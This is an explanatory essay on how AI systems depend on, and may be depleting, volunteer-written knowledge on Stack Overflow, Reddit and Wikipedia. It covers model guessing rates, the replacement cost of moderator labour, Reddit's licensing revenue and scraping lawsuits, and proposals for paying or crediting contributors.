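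Running code is the strongest substitute for public answers because it gives information that nobody needs to publish. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave AI agents simple problems in four obscure languages and a way to run their code. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Four weaker models solved between 11% and 66%. In the two most awkward languages, the best agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code, then ran the result and fixed what failed. More chances to run code helped the stronger agents but did little for the weaker ones.

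However, a program can run without errors and still be wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied repairs to programs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Some of these updates changed a program's result without causing an error. For example, a program that had printed "Priority.HIGH" printed "3" after an update. When models built repairs from prepared pieces of code, checks with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input based on the release notes reduced this to 6.5%. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs, few were wrong, but those were harder to catch. Of the wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% passed the checks with typical inputs, and 48% still passed when the unusual input was added.

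The useful input came from a written warning about what had changed. A forum comment such as "this breaks if the list is empty" serves the same purpose. An agent can confirm the warning by running code, but without the warning it may never try an empty list.

Documentation and source repositories provide many such warnings. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieving documentation and automatically checking the code reduced the use of invented and outdated libraries across five models. Repositories also hold bug reports, in which users describe what went wrong and maintainers reply. This is volunteer knowledge too, and some of it may have moved there from Stack Overflow. But a manual describes how a product should behave, and is less likely to mention that it fails with a particular graphics card or that a rival product would do the job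 better. Guides also go out of date, and Schmid and McDonald warn that old copies on users' computers could eventually do more harm than good.

Private conversations could fill some of these gaps. When a user tries a model's suggested fix and reports that it failed, the model's developer has evidence that no forum contains. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction with AI systems to become more valuable. But many people leave without reporting the result, and those who say a fix worked may not have noticed its side effects. No other expert sees the exchange and corrects it, and other AI developers can't learn from it.

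Paid experts can write and check answers on subjects that have little public text. They are especially useful when checking an answer requires training, as with a legal argument or a medical explanation. Their coverage is limited because a model developer has to know which questions to ask, whereas Stack Overflow's questions came from people who had just run into the problems. A database expert may not know that one version of the software corrupts backups on a particular system.

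Generating synthetic data can turn a manual into thousands of exercises, like the worked examples that Liu and colleagues used. These exercises help a model apply information that somebody has already recorded. If nobody has described a fault, in the manual or elsewhere, more exercises won't reveal it unless a program runs them and happens to trigger the fault.

Live search makes up for old training data but not for missing pages. It can find a correction published an hour ago but not one that a programmer left in a private conversation, and it may return an AI-written page that repeats the original mistake. Comparing several pages is a useful check only if their information came from different sources.

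An exchange for AI agents, such as the test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, could make some of the missing knowledge public again. Agents now run into many software faults themselves, and an agent that found a fix could post it for others to try on different computers. This would test the fix without relying on volunteers' time. Agreement from agents that hadn't tried the fix would be much weaker evidence. In Stack Overflow's own research, models judging other models' code agreed with wrong answers up to 72.5% of the time. Newer models are probably better judges, but agents built on the same model may still miss the same errors.

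### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

A lack of information makes a model unreliable only if the model answers anyway. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measured how often this happens in October and November 2026, using a test called AA-Omniscience. It calculates:

**guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly**

| Model | Guessing rate |
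|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the rest and gives 236 wrong answers, while the second guesses on 4% and gives 16. If missing public text means that each model can answer 50 fewer questions correctly, the first gives about 30 more wrong answers and the second gives 2 more. In this example, the number of wrong answers depends far more on the guessing rate than on the supply of public text, which limits how many questions a model can answer correctly.

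The developers of these models could all collect much the same public web pages, so a shortage of public answers can't explain most of the gap between 4% and 59%. Developers' choices probably explain more of it, particularly whether training rewards a model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the information. But the models also differ in design and in how much computation they use for each answer, and the test doesn't separate these influences. A low rate also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, since one that refused every question would score 0%.

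Training a model to admit ignorance may help least with facts that have changed. A model that knows little about a village may have some sense of its uncertainty. But a model that learned a function's name from thousands of pages has no reason to doubt it after a later version changes the name. Google's models showed no uncertainty about the new software kit and wrote code for the old one. A developer can make the model check the current documentation whenever the answer depends on a version or date, but this works only if the documentation contains the answer.

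### Knowledge that no program can check

The substitutes work best for software that somebody has documented and an agent can run, and much less well for workarounds to hardware faults. For example, unplugging a printer for 30 seconds might fix it when it stops responding after an update. A language model can't discover this by running code, and the manufacturer may never publish it. On a forum, ten people with the same printer can try the fix and report that it worked for eight of them, which provides test results from equipment that AI developers don't own.

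Local facts are similar, because somebody has to go to the place or ask a person who has. For example, a ferry may stop taking bicycles in winter although the timetable doesn't mention it. Much of this information comes from small businesses, clubs and councils. Their websites are mostly among the least connected, where Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text. A hairdresser who uses AI to tidy up a page can still give the right opening hours, but an AI-written guide to the hairdresser's town may have no first-hand source.

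Accounts of personal experience are even harder to check, because people can honestly disagree. Someone recovering from a knee operation may want to know when others could climb stairs again, and a programmer may want to know whether a library was still pleasant to use after three years. A model can give the official recovery time or test the library's speed, but it can't work out from that information what the recovery or the years of use were like. An AI-written account could also sound just as convincing as a real one.

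A researcher could measure the loss by collecting workarounds that repair staff know, sorting them by whether anyone had posted them publicly, and testing models on both groups, with and without live search. The workarounds in the two groups would need to be about equally common and equally hard to guess. Repeating the test each year with new faults would show whether fewer fixes were becoming public and whether models were learning them in other ways.

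## Who is paid for volunteer-curated text

Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Wikimedia Foundation all sell AI companies access to text that volunteers wrote and moderated. Nothing in the public terms of these deals gives volunteers a share. Someone who posts a fix for a printer, for example, earns nothing when an AI company trains a model on it.

### What it would cost to replace Reddit's moderators

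*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. Hiring people to do that work would have cost about $3.4 million a year, or 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

The estimate comes from moderation logs, which most subreddits keep private. The researchers found 84 active subreddits that published their logs through a bot. They also invited 400 randomly chosen subreddits, of which 36 agreed. They recruited six more through those subreddits' moderators. Excluding bots, the logs contained over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people.

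A log records when an action ended, but not how long it took. Li and colleagues therefore estimated an action's length as the time since the same moderator's previous action, if that was 60 seconds or less. Suppose a moderator removes three posts, the second 20 seconds after the first and the third 30 seconds after that. The last two removals count as 20 and 30 seconds, and the first gets that moderator's median time for a removal. If the moderator then reads an argument for ten minutes before banning someone, the ban also gets only a median time, probably a few seconds.

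Most actions probably take less than a minute. But the method undercounts slow decisions, such as checking whether a plausible answer is true, and most of the errors in a snapshot are ones that take a long time to find.

To cover the rest of Reddit, the researchers predicted each moderator's hours from public activity, especially comments marked with a moderator's badge. The predicted average for 21,522 active moderators was 78 seconds a day each. In the sample, a tenth of the moderators did 68% of the work, spending between 3 and 40 minutes a day. A second extrapolation method gave 359 to 611 hours a day for the whole site.

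The wage was $20 an hour, the median rate that 31 US freelancers advertised for similar work on UpWork, an online job marketplace:

**466 hours × 365 days × $20 ≈ $3.4 million**

The same hours would cost $1.0 million at the $6 hourly median for freelancers in the Philippines and $4.4 million at the US mean of $26.

The logs don't record time spent answering users' messages, debating decisions on Discord or writing moderation bots, and the estimate also excludes private subreddits. The missing work could be substantial. In 2018, Stack Overflow said that many of its network's 600 or so moderators volunteered more than ten hours a week. If half of them did, those 300 worked about 430 hours a day, nearly as much as the estimate for all of Reddit.

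Even an accurate count of moderators' hours would miss most volunteer curation, because it wouldn't include the work of people who vote on posts or report them.

### Why the cost of the work isn't its value

The $3.4 million is a replacement cost, the price of hiring someone else to do the same work. It doesn't measure what the work achieves. If a moderator takes 20 seconds to remove a post recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, the removal is valued at 11 cents at a rate of $20 an hour, regardless of how many people would have read the post.

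Valuing moderation at its replacement cost also requires assuming that the replacement would be as good. A freelancer could delete advertisements from r/AskHistorians, but probably couldn't tell an accurate account of a medieval tax from an invented one. Some work may be worth less than it would cost to replace, for example when two moderators review the same harmless post.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much advertising revenue Reddit gains when a moderator removes a harmful post. The value of moderation to AI developers is even harder to estimate. That would require comparing training data from the same forum with and without moderation, and nobody has run that experiment. Licence prices don't isolate the value of moderation, because they also cover the posts themselves, convenient access and protection from lawsuits.

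### Reddit's data revenue

In the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit valued its data contracts at a total of $203 million over two to three years. Its licence to Google is worth $60 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). OpenAI signed a separate deal with Reddit in 2024.

Reddit doesn't report licensing revenue separately but includes it in "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising, so the last column of the table is an upper limit on licensing revenue. Total revenue for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Reddit (2026), total revenue for the second from Reddit (2026), and all other figures from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

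| Quarter | Total revenue | Advertising | Other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $726 million | $690 million | $36 million |
| January–March 2026 | $663 million | $625 million | $38 million |
| April–June 2026 | $805 million | $762 million | $43 million |
| July–September 2026 | $895 million | $847 million | $48 million |

Other revenue for the year was about $165 million, or 5% of the total. At the 2020 estimate, paying moderators for all their logged hours would take about 2% of that $165 million.

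Advertising also depends on volunteers, since few companies want to advertise beside spam and abuse. Reddit therefore earns far more from moderated text by selling ads beside it than by licensing it to AI companies. The two businesses can conflict. Google's AI Overviews use Reddit posts to answer questions on the search page, and fewer people click through to Reddit as a result. Rijo reported that in October 2026, visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week. Reddit warned that its 130 million daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" by the end of the year.

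Reddit was reconsidering its licence with Google in July, and on that month's earnings call an analyst asked whether it might stop licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, said the range of outcomes was wide and that Reddit would try to get the most value for itself. He added that AI companies used Reddit's posts for training, for teaching models how to talk and as a search index, and that more buyers were interested. Investors wanted signed contracts, and Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

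Reddit could also make its text harder to copy. The blog post *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes a move to show posts only to logged-in users and compares two ways of charging AI companies: a flat licence fee and a payment each time a crawler copies a page. Payment per page would make a subreddit's value to Reddit easier to see, since Reddit could count how often AI companies paid for that subreddit's threads. But an old thread that a developer had already copied might earn nothing more, however much a model had learned from it.

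### Reddit's lawsuits over scraping

Reddit is also suing companies it says took its text without a licence. It accuses Anthropic of using bots to copy posts for training Claude. The suit makes five claims under state law, including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026, a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

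The order decides where the case will be heard. The court's statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer in full. The difference between contract and copyright matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence only against copyright claims. It also matters to volunteers, because Redditors keep the copyright in their posts, but the user agreement is a contract with Reddit, so any damages for breaching it will go to the company.

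The other case is in federal court in Manhattan. Reddit says SerpApi, a company that collects search results, took Reddit posts from Google's results pages and sold them to Perplexity, an AI search company. On 31 July 2026, the judge let most of the case continue, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. In November, Perplexity gave up its chosen law firm after Reddit raised concerns about the firm's past work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

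Critics think the public would be harmed if Reddit won its lawsuit over AI scraping. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) links the suit to companies walling off the web and charging for access. Volunteers could also lose, since many of them posted in public so that anyone could use what they wrote. Reddit replies that it hosts the discussions and has to protect its users' privacy, and that a company copying the site without permission can ignore users' wishes to delete their posts.

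### Stack Overflow and Wikimedia

Stack Overflow made licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 but didn't publish the prices. A year earlier, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had argued that AI companies should pay communities like Stack Overflow so that those communities could reinvest in themselves. This was reasonable, since the site was losing visitors to AI systems but still had to pay for servers and staff. But without published accounts, contributors can't tell how much of the licensing money the company has spent on the public site. One long-time user told ABC News that the company could be "inadvertently hurting its greatest resource", the people who donate their time.

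Wikimedia Enterprise charges only for faster and more convenient delivery, since anyone may copy Wikipedia for free. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too. The service brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the Foundation's revenue, and most of the rest came from donations. The money helps pay for servers, software and grants to volunteer groups, but editors receive no wage for editing.

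A little money has reached Reddit's volunteers in other ways, though not as payment for moderating. In 2022 the company set aside $1 million for grants to community projects. When it listed on the stock market in 2024, it let some users and moderators buy shares at the offer price. The shares closed nearly 50% higher on the first day, so those with savings to invest could have made a good profit.

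### Why someone writes a free answer

Volunteers have always worked without pay, so the lack of a share doesn't by itself explain why they might stop. In Pang and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people share knowledge when benefits such as reputation, reciprocity and belonging outweigh the time and effort. For a single answer, a simple version is:

**what the writer learns + thanks from readers > effort**

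Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to explain how to fix a failed backup. The programmer values what they learn by working it out at 10 minutes of effort, and each vote or thank-you from a reader at one minute. If 40 readers respond, the programmer's benefit is 10 + 40 = 50 minutes, which exceeds the 30 minutes of work, so the programmer writes the answer. If the answer saves 1,000 people 20 minutes each, the total saving is about 333 hours, nearly all of it for other people.

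Now suppose most of those people instead ask an AI system trained on the forum. The answer would save them just as much time, but only ten people would visit the page and thank the programmer. The programmer's benefit falls to 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, which is less than the effort, so the programmer doesn't write the answer. Everyone loses the 333 hours because the programmer's reward was slightly more than ten minutes too small.

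AI can also make answering easier for experts. It can shorten the 30 minutes by drafting the explanation, and it can take over repetitive questions that they find dull. The most active answerers on Stack Overflow wrote only about 5% fewer answers per week after ChatGPT's release, so the inequality still held for many of them. AI has mainly added to moderators' work, because they have more plausible text to check.

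A licensing deal can change the inequality even if the number of readers stays the same. Pang and colleagues suggest that platforms' new business models may drive people away by violating reciprocity. A volunteer who enjoyed giving an answer to strangers may enjoy it less when a company sells the answer. Others may not mind, or may be glad more people can use it.

### Formal models of the problem

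*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025), by Boaz Taitler and Omer Ben-Porat, develops this argument more fully by modeling how people choose between an AI system and a forum like Stack Overflow. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it, and the AI system goes out of date unless its owner pays to retrain it. Each person chooses whichever is better at the time. The forum weakens as people leave, and in some cases everyone ends up worse off than if the AI system had never existed. The title refers to a result about traffic, in which opening a new road can make every journey slower.

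*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes a remedy. An AI company could have its system hold back on questions about new subjects, which would send people to the forum, and their discussions would improve later versions of the system. In the paper's model, this can raise both the company's revenue and users' welfare in the long run. In practice, a competitor could answer the new questions immediately and still learn from the forum, so no single company has much reason to hold back.

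*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, concerns society's knowledge in general. People who work something out for themselves benefit from it and add a little to what everyone knows. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. If their effort is sensitive enough to the advice, and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this collapse less likely.

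That last result supports spending on forums and wikis, but it assumes that shared knowledge comes from human effort. An AI agent that tests software and publishes what it finds would weaken that assumption. All three papers are theoretical. They show that a harmful loop is possible under their assumptions, but they don't estimate how close Stack Overflow or any other site is to one.

### Paying volunteers

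In the backup example, a payment worth 15 minutes would raise the benefit from 20 to 35 minutes, enough for the programmer to write the answer. But payment can weaken other motives, an effect called crowding out. If being paid halved the satisfaction of learning and helping, the total benefit would be 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and the programmer still wouldn't write the answer.

Crowding out can happen in practice. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), Israeli students went out to collect money for charity. Unpaid students collected an average of 239 shekels, more than those who received 1% of what they collected (154) or 10% (219). However, collecting for charity is very different from moderating a forum, and a large enough payment might have overcome the effect.

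Yan Chen, Teck-Hua Ho and Yong-Mi Kim ran a field experiment on Google Answers, a site where people paid researchers to answer their questions. Higher prices produced longer answers, but not better ones. Researchers with better reputations gave better answers. Paying by volume could be especially bad for training data, since anyone can now produce long answers with AI. Paying moderators for each removal would similarly reward needless removals.

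A company that starts to pay some of its volunteers may also prompt the others to claim in court that they are employees. Volunteer moderators at America Online, an early internet company, made that claim in a 1999 class action.

Sharing licence revenue among everyone who contributed would give each person very little. Reddit has about 26 billion posts and comments, so $165 million would come to about 0.6 cents per post or comment. Dividing the money equally among 21,522 moderators would give each about $7,700 a year, which is enough to matter. But that would leave out the people who wrote the posts, and it would pay a moderator who made one removal a month as much as one who worked every evening.

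### Better tools and more staff

Spending on tools avoids most of these problems because it reduces effort without putting a price on anyone's contribution. The evidence is also stronger. When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot stopped working in 2011, bad edits stayed up nearly twice as long, so a good tool can save volunteers a lot of work or let them do more in the same time. Li and colleagues suggest that Reddit's moderators could ask the company for as many hours of software engineering as they give in moderation, which would be about 58 people working eight hours every day.

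Some moderators have also wanted Reddit to hire paid staff to help them. Staff could handle spam and abusive messages, which require little knowledge of the subject, and leave disputed answers to people who know the community. But this risks giving the company more control over what stays up, and many moderators value their independence at least as much as the help.

### Credit and links

Many contributors want credit, and it is easy to give. Stack Overflow's and Wikipedia's licences already require anyone who reuses the text to name its source. But links in AI answers don't seem to bring back enough readers. In the randomised experiment on Google's search page, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by about 40%. Reddit says the summaries don't yet help websites as much as the old lists of links did.

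Credit might work better if it didn't depend on a visit to the site. An AI company could tell Stack Overflow how often its system had retrieved each answer, and Stack Overflow could tell the author, "Your answer helped 4,000 people this month." Such recognition may keep people contributing. In an experiment by Jana Gallus on German-language Wikipedia, new editors who received a purely symbolic award were about 20% more likely to stay active the following month. This form of credit would work for retrieval, where the system can record which page it used. It is much harder to trace a model's output to particular answers among the millions it was trained on.

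### A say over licences

Companies could ask communities before selling their text. A subreddit might allow its posts in search but not in training, or agree to a licence if the money paid for better tools. The 2023 agreement at Stack Exchange shows that volunteers and a company can negotiate detailed rules, although it came only after a strike and covered moderation rather than licences. No large site has given its communities a vote on each AI deal, so there is little evidence about whether a vote would keep people contributing.

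It would also be hard to decide who should vote. Li and colleagues point out that a few very active moderators could dominate negotiations with Reddit. Those moderators might not want the same things as the people who write the posts. Contributors who want their work to be free for everyone would object to any exclusive deal. On Stack Overflow, a vote could affect the company's own services but couldn't withdraw the old answers, because their licence is irrevocable.

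### Public money

Governments could pay for some of this work because most of the benefit goes to people who never visit the site. Li and colleagues propose a "volunteer-dependence" tax based on the market price of the volunteer labour a company uses, and public funding for independent auditors to measure that labour. The tax would raise very little, since even the full $3.4 million they estimate for Reddit's volunteer labour is about 0.1% of the company's revenue over the past year. It could also encourage companies to replace volunteers with software to lower their tax bill.

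Paying for the text itself may be more promising, at least for small languages. Greenland's bilingual government documents may have helped improve AI translation of Greenlandic, although nobody has measured by how much. But these documents cover only what a government needs to write about. For models to learn about everyday subjects, such as how people in Nuuk fix their boats, public money would also have to support a forum or a newspaper.
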